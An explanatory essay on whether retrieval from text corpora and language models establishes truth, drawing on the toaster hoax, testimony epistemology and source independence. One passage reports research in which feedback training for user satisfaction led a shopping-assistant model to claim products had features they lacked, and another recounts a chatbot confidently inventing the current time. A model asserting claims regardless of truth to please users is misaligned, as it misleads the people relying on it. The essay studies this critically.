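# What retrieval from large text collections can establish, and how written errors spread

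## What a text collection, a retrieval and an established claim are

A corpus is a large collection of texts, such as a library, the web, or the material developers use to train a language model (a program that predicts text). Retrieval means finding what is written in a corpus, either by searching the texts or by asking a model trained on them. This usually works for looking up facts such as train times and capital cities. But a retrieval shows first of all that somebody wrote something, and we need further reasons to conclude that what they wrote is true.

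In February 2012 a student named Alex edited Wikipedia's article on the toaster to claim that Alan MacMasters, the friend sitting next to him, had invented it in Edinburgh in 1893. A year later he added a biography of the imaginary inventor, with a photograph of himself doctored to look Victorian. More than a dozen books repeated the story, and a primary school held a day in the inventor's memory. The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a fifteen-year-old noticed that the photograph looked edited. The reporter Marco Silva, who reconstructed the hoax in the BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022), traced the first commercially successful electric toaster to a patent that Frank Shailor submitted for General Electric in 1909. For ten years, anyone who looked up the toaster's inventor on Wikipedia got the wrong name, even though the search correctly returned what the encyclopedia contained.

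### Three statements about one claim

Let p be the claim that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. "The corpus contains p" is true if at least one text in it asserts p. "Most of the corpus says p" is true if more than half of the texts that take a position on the question assert p. The result depends on which texts one includes and whether one counts copies separately. The statement "p is true" is about what happened in a workshop in Edinburgh, not about any text.

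Whether a claim is true, whether it appears in any text and whether most texts support it are separate questions. The toaster claim appeared in many texts and was false. On the day a discovery is published, it may appear in only one text and contradict every older one. The number of spoons in a particular kitchen drawer is a fact that nobody has written down. Nobody seems to have counted whether most texts on the history of the toaster ever credited MacMasters, but a majority would not have made the claim true.

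A harder problem arises when a corpus contains both p and its denial. In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult* (2025), the neuroscientist Romain Brette disputes the idea that a large language model (LLM) knows whatever knowledge its training corpus holds, so that more text means more knowledge. That idea assumes a consistent corpus, but real ones include both the sentence that the Earth is round and the sentence that it is flat. Brette thinks keeping only academic textbooks would not solve this, because science at any moment contains rival theories and conflicting interpretations of the same facts. A statistical model of such texts does not settle their disputes. It gives one answer or the opposite depending on the prompt, and it gives either with confidence, because combining two assertive texts does not produce a hesitant one. Merely adding books or enlarging the model does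 not help.

The main argument applies to card catalogs as well as language models. When texts disagree about a claim p, the question "what does the corpus say about p?" has no single answer until someone supplies a rule for choosing, such as going with the majority or with the most recent text. Defining the content of a corpus as everything that follows from its sentences also fails, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *How a computer should think* (1977), by the logician Nuel Belnap, addresses this problem for a machine that answers questions from several informants. The machine has four possible replies about p: "true" if some source has asserted it and none has denied it, "false" if some source has denied it and none has asserted it, "both" if sources have asserted and denied it, and "neither" if no source has done either. A reply of "true" means only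 that the machine has been told p.

This argument does not fully support Brette's conclusion that language models "will always bullshit". If one text in ten thousand calls the Earth flat, a model asked about the Earth's shape may still answer that it is round nearly every time. Texts also record who holds which view and what others have objected to it, and a system can use that information. The argument does show that a system needs a rule for choosing among the texts in addition to storing them, but it does not settle whether a particular rule chooses well.

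### Looking documents up

A search program first builds an index that lists, for each word, the documents containing it. It answers a query by combining these lists. A search of Shakespeare for plays with "Brutus" and "Caesar" but without "Calpurnia" returns *Antony and Cleopatra* and *Hamlet*. *Hamlet* matches because Polonius, remembering the time he acted Caesar, says "Brutus killed me." The search correctly finds the words, but they aren't evidence of how Polonius died.

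In a large collection thousands of documents may match, so the program also tries to rank them by relevance. According to the textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a document is relevant if it addresses the need behind the query. In the chapter's example, a person wants to know whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attacks more than white wine does. An article is relevant to that person whether it answers yes or no. The usual scores are precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant documents that the search returned. Neither measures accuracy, so a search engine could reach 100 percent on both even if every article about wine in the collection was mistaken.

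Web search companies aim for reliable results as well as relevant ones. Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023) list both as goals. They also say that Google's systems often cannot determine from the words or images alone whether something is incorrect, so the systems rely on "signals" such as how many good pages link to a page. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* says that links from prominent websites are generally a good sign that information is trustworthy. Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Search Know What Is Reliable Information* (2024) reports that when someone asked Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, whether the company verifies that content is accurate, he answered that its systems try to detect reliable information, and he mentioned consensus about facts.

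Links and consensus are useful clues, but they only reflect what other people have written. They measure something close to "most of the corpus says p", so each website that repeated the MacMasters story and linked to it would have made a false story look better supported. Google also works with about 16,000 outside raters, who consider, among other things, whether a result is accurate. It uses their ratings to evaluate and improve its ranking systems, but no single rating directly moves a page up or down.

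### Asking a model

A language model on its own generates text instead of returning documents. Its developers split the training texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that actually came next become slightly more probable. After training, the developers keep the weights, which hold a compressed and partial trace of the texts. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

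A language model is therefore trained to produce likely continuations of text. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words most probably follow that phrase in the mass of human writing, though they seem to be asking about the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions because most people who wrote about the landing got it right.

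*Beyond the Black Box* (2024) explains mathematically why the two questions can have different answers. Training minimizes a penalty called cross-entropy, −Σ f(w) log q(w), where f(w) is the share of cases in which the token w follows a given prompt in the training texts and q(w) is the probability that the model assigns to it. The penalty is smallest when q equals f, so the ideal model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus. Suppose that ten texts contain the words "the electric toaster was invented by", that seven continue with MacMasters and three with one other name, and that each name is a single token. A model that assigns the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns MacMasters only 0.1 and the other name 0.9 has an average penalty of 1.64, regardless of who actually invented the toaster.

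Confusingly, search evaluation and language modeling both use the word "truth" for their targets. In search evaluation, "ground truth" is a person's judgment that a document is relevant. In language modeling, the "true" distribution that a model is trained to approximate is a distribution over texts, as *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) explains.

Two qualifications apply. First, developers nearly always train a model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Shanahan thinks this changes the question only slightly, to which likely words the raters would approve of, though he grants that it can improve factual accuracy. How much accuracy improves must depend on whether the raters can recognize a correct answer. Second, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model as a statistical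 model that does not encode reference, truth conditions or evidential constraints, but the training target alone does not prove this claim about the inside of the model. The target determines which outputs get a low penalty, but not how the network computes them. Keeping track of the facts might be one good way to predict what people write about them.

### What "establish" means

Establishing a claim means supporting it with evidence that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false. This idea comes from the philosophy of statistics. Deborah Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data warrant a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. In *Sensitivity and Severity* (2023), she explains in everyday terms that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing has been done that could have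 found flaws in it.

The Wikipedia article doesn't support its claim about who invented the toaster. Alex told the BBC that he and his friends "had no idea who invented the toaster", so the article would have read the same whoever had invented it. A patent does support the claim that Shailor applied for one, because without an application there would most likely be no patent to find.

A claim can be very probable without being established. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, any given ticket will almost certainly lose, but the evidence for this, the description of the lottery, would be the same if that ticket were the winner. Mayo also discusses a case from *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022). Security footage shows ninety-nine prisoners attacking a guard while one refuses to join in, and officials charge Ryan, a prisoner picked arbitrarily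 from the yard. There is a 99% chance that Ryan is guilty, but the footage doesn't show whether he attacked the guard or was the one who refused.

Whether a sentence's presence in an encyclopedia counts as evidence for what it says depends on what the reader knows about how it got there. If a reader knows only that 99 percent of the encyclopedia's sentences are true, any one sentence is a good bet, which is enough for a pub quiz. If the reader also knows that the editors check each claim in a way that would catch most errors, the sentence's presence starts to count as evidence, because a false sentence would probably have been caught.

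Testing a claim against a single convenient rival can make it look better supported than it is. In an example Mayo discusses, seeing a white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, which makes "90 percent of swans are white" look strong by comparison. But the sighting does almost nothing to rule out 30 or 60 percent. Likewise, a document showing that one person did not invent the toaster does not establish that the next candidate did.

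This standard is closely related to what philosophers call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge requires sensitivity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that most epistemologists now reject the proposal. Their main objection is that it leads to two conclusions that are very awkward to accept together. George can see his hands, and if he had just lost them he would not believe he had them, so under this rule he can know that he has hands. But if a demon were deceiving a handless George, George would still believe that no demon was deceiving him, so he cannot know that he is not the demon's handless victim. This is an objection to sensitivity as part of a definition of knowledge. As a standard for evidence, the test is less demanding, because a patent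 has to separate the claim only from the ways in which it might realistically be false, and those do not include deception by a demon.

### What makes a claim true

Whether a retrieved text can pass this test depends on the kind of claim. Some claims are about the record itself, such as that Polonius says "Brutus killed me" or that a statute sets a certain maximum fine. The text makes these claims true, so retrieval can settle them directly. If the play lacked those words, an honest search of the play would not have found them. The copy still has to be genuine and the statute current, and a negative claim, such as that an author never used a certain word, requires a search of everything the author wrote. The form of retrieval also matters. A lookup returns the text of the statute, while a model working from its weights alone produces a sentence about the statute that somebody still has to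 check against the text.

Other claims are about the world, such as how much iron lentils contain or who first walked on the Moon. Someone has to have measured the iron, and a retrieved figure is good evidence only to the extent that it depends on that measurement. Readers who haven't measured it themselves rely on testimony, which is a statement by someone else taken as a reason to believe what it says.

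A reader can establish a mathematical claim, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers or that no fraction equals the square root of two, by checking a proof line by line. A theorem could not have been false, so the "had the claim been false" test applies to the checking instead, and asks whether the check would probably have found a gap in the proof if there were one. Retrieval can therefore do more for a theorem than for an empirical claim, such as one about lentils, because a retrieved text can contain the whole proof, which the reader then only has to check. A text that merely states the result is still testimony.

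Shanahan gives two other examples alongside the Armstrong one. In "Twinkle twinkle", the only fact at issue is that "little star" comes next in the rhyme, while Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact about Tolkien's imaginary world. In all three cases the language model performs the same basic operation, which is to supply a likely continuation, and the user has to know which sort of fact is wanted.

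Law is a borderline case. Suppose a housing act requires landlords to give "reasonable notice" before a visit, and a tenant asks whether a text message the evening before is enough. A search can establish that the act contains those two words. It can also find court rulings, which in many legal systems partly make the law they report. If a court has already ruled on evening text messages, the tenant's question is very nearly one about the record. Otherwise, no text contains the answer yet, even if many lawyers have written down what they expect it to be.

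## When a written statement gives its reader knowledge

People learn most of what they know about history, science and current affairs from what others have said or written. Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol in a chemistry handbook seems to know it afterwards, although they have measured nothing. The reasoning behind that verdict has four steps:

1. The text states p.
2. The reader is entitled to accept what the text states.
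3. The statement is suitably connected to the fact that p.
4. So a reader who believes p because the text states it knows that p.

Even the first step can go wrong. The BBC's account of the toaster hoax mentions the claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster in order to report that it is false. If a search returns only the claim, the BBC will appear to be making it.

Philosophers disagree more about entitlement and connection. Entitlement is whether it is reasonable for readers to believe the text, given what they have to go on. Connection is whether the statement depends on the facts, which readers may be unable to tell. A teacher who had read about MacMasters in an encyclopedia and several printed books had fairly good grounds for believing the story, but the story had no basis in fact.

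### May a reader accept an unsigned sentence?

David Hume held in 1748 that a report gives us reason to believe it only because experience has taught us that such reports usually match the facts. He still thought that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers who follow Hume on this are called reductionists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they require the hearer to have positive reasons to think the statement reliable and no undefeated reason to think it false. The positive reasons must not themselves rest on more testimony.

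The first condition is hard to meet if the reasons have to cover testimony in general. To check that Alice tells the truth, I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill, I may have to ask Carly. Nobody has time to confirm more than a small part of medicine or history in person. Many reductionists therefore require only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular occasion, such as a friend's record of being right about new puppies, which anyone can check by visiting. But small children learn from their parents long before they can check anything, and a traveler seems justified in believing a stranger who says the hotel is three blocks away.

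Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, with some sense of when not to believe it. A hearer may therefore accept a statement by default and needs reasons only for doubting it. Tyler Burge defended this view in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is a source of truth unless there is reason to think otherwise.

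Suppose a search returns a sentence stating that a certain bridge opened in 1887, from an unsigned page on a website the reader has never seen. On Hume's view, the reader needs evidence from experience to believe it, perhaps that dates on local history pages have usually proved correct and that few people have a motive to invent one. On Reid's and Burge's view, the reader may believe it without such evidence. Critics think this makes the reader gullible. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens dropping a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or accept the report, and believing it seems irrational. Perrine's *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* argues that Lackey's counterexample fails.

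Readers of web pages may always have some reason for doubt, because everyone who uses the web knows that it contains hoaxes, spam and stale pages. If that general knowledge counts against each unsigned sentence, default trust no longer covers the bridge example, and the reader needs positive reasons, as Hume required. If it doesn't count, default trust covers the toaster article too. Lackey takes a middle position, in which the reader needs only enough reason for relying on the source not to be irrational, but the source must in fact be reliable. Whether the reader gains knowledge then depends largely on the connection between the statement and the fact, which the reader often cannot inspect.

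### Does the writer have to know it?

On one account, testimony passes knowledge along but doesn't create it, so a reader can come to know p from a text only if its writer knew p. Defenders compare testimony with memory, because a person can't remember that p without having known it before.

Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist who teaches fourth grade. She has read the textbooks on evolution but doesn't believe them. She still teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils seem to learn this from Stella even though she doesn't know it, since knowledge requires belief.

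Defenders of the transmission view answer that someone earlier in the chain did know it, such as whoever wrote Stella's textbook. Another of Lackey's cases avoids this reply. An eye doctor tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. He is usually right, but this time the drops have no such effect. Persia irrationally ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot and later tells her friend Fred about it. Persia doesn't know that there was a badger, since she had good reason to distrust her eyes, and nobody came before her in the chain. Fred, who has heard nothing about the drops, does seem to know. *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety* (Horvath 2008) considers the weaker claim that someone in the chain must have access to a source of knowledge other than testimony. This claim would survive such cases, since Persia had her eyes, but the paper then offers a counterexample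 to it.

Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than from the speaker's beliefs. Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, summarizes her position as saying that we can learn from people who don't believe what they say, provided that the statement itself is reliable, safe and sensitive. A statement is safe if it could not easily have been false. Nozick required sensitivity of beliefs, but Lackey's condition applies it to the statement. Her view fits written records well, since a typesetter may set a table of boiling points without believing or even understanding any of it, and readers can still learn from the table. If Lackey is right, a language model's lack of beliefs would not by itself prevent people from learning from it.

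A true statement can also fail to give knowledge because of how the hearer forms beliefs. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin tells him. Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, but Quinn would have believed him even with massive evidence that Kevin was joking, so Lackey judges that Quinn doesn't know that Kevin is moving. Someone who accepts whatever comes first in a list of search results doesn't gain knowledge from it either, even if it is true.

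### A page that is right by accident

A town library's web page gives the weekday closing time as six o'clock. A librarian typed this in March 2019, when it was correct. In 2022 the library started staying open until eight, but nobody changed the page. Last month the council cut the budget and the library went back to closing at six. Again, nobody changed the page. Today a reader looks up the hours, believes that the library closes at six, and is right.

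This reader has a true belief and good grounds for it, since the page belongs to the library and shows no sign of neglect. But if the council had not changed the budget, the page would still give six o'clock and the reader would be wrong. Bertrand Russell described a similar case in 1948, in which someone looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time. Most philosophers would say that neither person has knowledge.

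The transmission view and Lackey's view both imply that the reader doesn't gain knowledge here, but for different reasons. On the transmission view, the librarian couldn't pass on knowledge of today's opening hours, having known the 2019 hours but having had no way of knowing today's. On Lackey's view, the statement is not sensitive, because it would have stayed on the page whatever the council decided, and not safe, because it would have been false if the council had decided a month later.

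If a staff member compared the page with the actual hours every Monday, the reader would know the closing time from the same words. The sentence doesn't show whether anyone checks it, so a reader has to find out how the library maintains its page. If the page says it was last updated in March 2019, a reader who notices the date has less reason to believe that the library closes at six today, but very good reason to believe that it did in March 2019.

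### Plato, Locke and Lynch on borrowed knowledge

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when questioned, and written words likewise always repeat the same thing. They also reach readers who cannot understand them, and they need their author to defend them. A reader who is puzzled by a sentence or suspects a mistake can't ask it what it means or how the writer knows.

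The complaint is fair about a single text but less so about a whole literature. A reader can't ask the handbook to explain its figure for ethanol, but can look up the measurement it cites or compare the figure with another handbook's. Fixed wording also lets successive readers check the same claim against the facts, whereas a speaker can change the claim when questioned.

A chatbot does answer questions, but that helps only if its later answers draw on real grounds for its original answer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model gave the current time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, it apologized and agreed that it could not know the time. Plato wanted questions to bring out the speaker's grounds, but in this exchange the questioner had to supply the crucial information.

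John Locke went further in the *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), writing that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. In his view, if one person works something out and another takes it over, only the first has knowledge and the second has an opinion. By this standard hardly anyone knows their own date of birth, which is a strong reason to reject it as an account of knowledge.

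Another reply to Locke, which the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the inheritance view, is that readers acquire the evidence along with the opinion. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, the friend's belief rests on the mathematician's proof. This can't be quite right either. In a case the encyclopedia describes, one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole the curry from a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, but if you had inherited both bodies of evidence, they would conflict. Locke's remark is more plausible as a claim about understanding. The mathematician's friend may know that the theorem is true without being able to say which of its assumptions matter or to adapt it to a new problem.

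In *The Internet of Us* (2016), Michael Lynch uses the term "Google-knowing" for the quick, passive way we take in facts by looking them up online. He grants that it can be real knowledge, but he worries that people who rely on it too much get out of the habit of giving reasons and of understanding how facts are connected. He imagines a society in which everyone has had a smartphone connected to their brain for generations. When a disaster destroys the network, people find that they no longer know how to learn things in any other way.

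The best reply to Lynch is that no one can understand everything, and looking up most things leaves time to understand a few well. This reply is stronger for some tasks than others. Looking up the answer is enough for a patient who wants to know whether two drugs interact, but a pharmacist who has to decide what to do about the interaction also needs to understand it.

### Is a model's answer testimony?

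When a language model answers a question, often no person has composed or checked the answer, and this affects whether the reader is entitled to believe it. Reid defends trusting testimony by default because people are disposed to tell the truth, and Burge does so because intelligible language is linked to a rational source. Neither reason applies to a model without further argument. A reader who follows Hume can judge the model like any other source, by how often its answers to similar questions have proved correct.

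Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't give testimony. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that asserting something means taking on a responsibility to defend the claim with reasons and to act accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favorite toy and flee, doesn't really mean it. They add that machines can't be responsible for what they do, and so can't assert anything or testify. They conclude that a machine's "assertions" give us no reason to believe them unless one or more people accept responsibility for them.

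That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A tree's rings are good evidence of its age, even though no one is responsible for their accuracy. Even with human speakers, responsibility to the listener may matter less than it seems. In an example from Lackey, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger, Evelyn, overhears. Your friend has given an assurance only to you, but if you and Evelyn know the same things about your friend, your belief seems no better supported than hers. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", but thinks that a passenger who discovers that a machine is speaking still has the same basis for believing them. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) discusses Fricker's example.

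Responsibility may still improve the connection indirectly, because people who have to answer for mistakes have a motive to prevent them. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the parties it deals with can sanction it. They argue that models trained only to predict text fail the first condition, while models tuned for correctness may meet it but fail the second. Courts have begun to sanction the owners instead. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the defense that the chatbot was a third party.

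Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states something, is generated and delivered by a system with no human directly involved, and is experienced by people as similar to human speech. None of these conditions requires the output to be accurate, so a fabricated answer can count as AI-testimony. *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, an article from June 2026, also defends the idea of AI testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating AI as if it were a human testifier, but only as a model for answering questions in social epistemology.

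*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) instead examines what a system must be like to warrant reliance on it, without crediting it with beliefs or intentions. It adapts two requirements that philosophers place on trustworthy human speakers: competence and attention to the needs of the people who depend on them. The resulting conditions presuppose that the system's answers are accurate, so accuracy has to be secured separately.

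### The charge of bullshit

Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech by someone who doesn't care whether what they say is true, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply the term to ChatGPT. They argue that the program is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they match its design, which is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. They call this "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for speech that is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.

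Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but nobody calls that bullshit. Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find north by tracking only the Earth's magnetic field. The most probable next word is often also the true one, as when a model completes a sentence naming the first person on the Moon.

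The objection about motives mainly concerns hard bullshit, because the soft kind requires no motive. The compass is the better objection because it shows that something incapable of caring about truth can still produce output that depends on the facts, which is what a reader needs. The comparison also suggests that a model is a poor guide where the most common sentence is false, just as a compass is near the magnetic pole.

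DeVilling traces the indifference to training on human feedback. If raters prefer helpful, fluent and confident answers, and nothing in the reward measures truth, a model will learn to sound reliable whether or not it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this with a measure they call the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between a model's belief in a statement and whether it then claims the statement is true. The researchers treat the probability the model assigns to the statement when asked a multiple-choice question as its belief. Suppose a model assigns two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one from each pair and denies the rest, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes also scores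 0, because the index measures indifference to the truth, and consistent lying isn't indifference.

In the main experiment, models acted as shopping assistants in 3,600 scenarios. The information given to the model showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. Before feedback training, Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 percent of cases where it did not and 20.9 percent of cases where the information was missing. After training for immediate user satisfaction, those figures rose to 67.9 and 84.5 percent, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts but not much more confused about them.

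These results support DeVilling's view of this kind of training, but they count against the idea that predicting text makes every model equally indifferent to truth. The same model followed the facts much more closely before the feedback training, and a reward for accuracy could have the opposite effect. The index also can't show that a model is right, because a model that has learned a popular falsehood and repeats it consistently gets a good score.

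### Models as instruments

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects treating a chatbot's answers as either testimony or instrument readings, and proposes to speak of "technology-based beliefs" instead. He argues that instruments such as compasses give signs that people interpret, while a chatbot produces sentences. In practice, a model is also harder to calibrate than an instrument. A thermometer measures one quantity, so a few comparisons with a known temperature show how far to trust it. A model answers questions about almost anything, and its record on capital cities is little evidence of its accuracy on drug doses.

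Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, sets aside the question of labels and looks at how an answer was produced. Logs, standards and later checks can expose a mistake in the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" when it comes from a calibrated laboratory test. But when a model trained only on text produces the same words because such numbers are typical of laboratory reports, nothing connects them to the sample. Reynolds argues that we should judge the whole arrangement of a model with its tools, records and human reviewers. His framework predicts that each addition will help only with tasks that need it, so access to records should help most where the model lacks the records it needs. He proposes tests of this prediction but reports no results.

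Reynolds also distinguishes corrections made before a model was trained from corrections that can still affect its answers afterward. Chemists measured the boiling point of ethanol and corrected one another's results long before anyone trained a language model, and training can preserve the figure they reached. Since the boiling point doesn't change, a model that has learned the figure can go on giving it correctly. But the library's closing time does change, and a model without access to current information is like the page that nobody updates. If the model gives the right closing time after the budget cut, it does so by luck.

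## Why many agreeing texts can count as one source

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its report is true. The passage is about memory. Someone unsure when a train leaves might check their recollection against a mental picture of the timetable, but that picture comes from the same memory. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the remark that "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

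The second copy of the paper could show that the first was a forgery or a misprint, so it is evidence about what the paper printed. But both copies would carry the same report whether or not the event had happened. Someone who finds a sentence on five websites may be in the same position as the man with the newspapers, or may have five separate reasons to believe it.

### What independence means

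Take two sources, X and Y, that each affirm or deny a claim p. They are independent with respect to p if two conditions hold:

P(Y affirms p | X affirms p, and p is true) = P(Y affirms p | p is true)

P(Y affirms p | X affirms p, and p is false) = P(Y affirms p | p is false)

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* defines two sources, X and Y, as independent about a claim p if, once we suppose that p is true, learning what X said doesn't change how likely Y is to affirm p, and the same holds once we suppose that p is false. It also explains why the definition needs these suppositions. Two students who each get five-sixths of the same true-or-false logic problems right must agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they have never met. They agree because both are good at logic, which is no reason to discount their agreement.

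Barnett shows that sources can lose their independence without copying or any other contact. Suppose that millions of people judge the sex of chickens by their strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One person, Dawn, uses head movements, an equally reliable method. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and everyone else judges it male. Even if each of the millions discovered their method alone, one person's verdict is enough to predict the rest. Their agreement therefore counts as one opinion, and an onlooker should think either sex equally likely. Similarly, two guidebooks that take a bridge's opening date from the same faulty plaque count as one source for that date, even if neither author has read the other's book.

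Agreement between dependent sources can also be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones. Barnett imagines two students who are each right five-sixths of the time. Each is strong where the other is weak, so they never make the same mistake, and any answer they agree on is certainly right.

### Five reports, worked through

Suppose each of five sources affirms p with probability 0.8 if p is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before reading them, we give p odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. To update the odds, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting these reports if p is true divided by the probability of getting them if p is false. One affirmation has a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so it raises the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 percent.

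If the five sources are independent, we multiply their probabilities. The probability that all five affirm p is 0.8⁵ = 0.328 if p is true and 0.4⁵ = 0.0102 if p is false. The ratio is 2⁵ = 32. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 32 gives odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 percent.

If the last four are pure copies of the first, they affirm p whenever the first does. The probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.4, so the ratio stays at 2 and the odds at 1 to 2.

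Now suppose that each later source copies the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise reports independently. Given that the first has affirmed p, a later source does so with probability

- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if p is true
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 if p is false

Each later affirmation therefore multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.94, or about 1.043. Four of them multiply the odds by 1.043⁴, or about 1.18, and all five affirmations together multiply them by 2 × 1.18, or about 2.36. The odds become 2.36 to 4, a probability of about 37 percent. Since an independent source multiplies the odds by 2, the five affirmations count as about 1.24 independent sources (2^1.24 ≈ 2.36).

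| The five sources | All affirm p if it is true | All affirm p if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.328 | 0.010 | 32 | 89% |
| Copy with probability 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.312 | 2.36 | 37% |
| Pure copies | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2 | 33% |

Partial copying makes unanimity about twice as likely when the claim is true, but about thirty times as likely when it is false. Five independent sources would agree on a falsehood only about once in a hundred times, so their agreement is evidence that we probably would not see if the claim were false. Agreement among sources that mostly copy is not evidence of this kind. It would take the first source and 67 of these copiers to provide as much evidence as five independent sources.

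A later source that disagrees with the first is much more informative than one that agrees. If one of the four later sources denies p, it can't have copied the first, so its denial has the full weight of an independent one, 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. If four sources assert p, mostly by copying, and one denies it, the probability of p is about 16 percent, lower than before any source had reported. If all five were independent, the same four-to-one split would make the probability 57 percent.

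These results vary with how the sources came to depend on each other. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticizes the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's attempt to prove that agreement among more autonomous experts is always more reliable, other things being equal. Dellsén assumes that a more autonomous group and a less autonomous one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. The less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so under this assumption its extra agreements must all be on false hypotheses. If we assume instead that the groups are equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, agreement in the less autonomous group is more reliable.

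A writer who corrects an earlier book depends on it, but the writer's agreement with it still adds some evidence. In one of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answers to a logic exam and then checks them. If Beth is right five-sixths of the time and Chad catches half of her mistakes, an answer they agree on has a 10/11 chance of being right, or 91 percent. The chance is 83 percent for Beth alone and 96 percent when two independent students as good as Beth agree.

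### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet proved the most famous result about the value of many judgments in 1785. It concerns jurors who vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors are right or wrong independently of each other, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of jurors grows. When each juror is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right 64.8 percent of the time, and the majority in a jury of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

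The independence condition almost never holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that secret ballots stop jurors from influencing each other's votes but don't remove common causes of those votes. The jurors have still heard the same witnesses and sat in the same hot room. If a convincing witness lied, many jurors will be wrong together.

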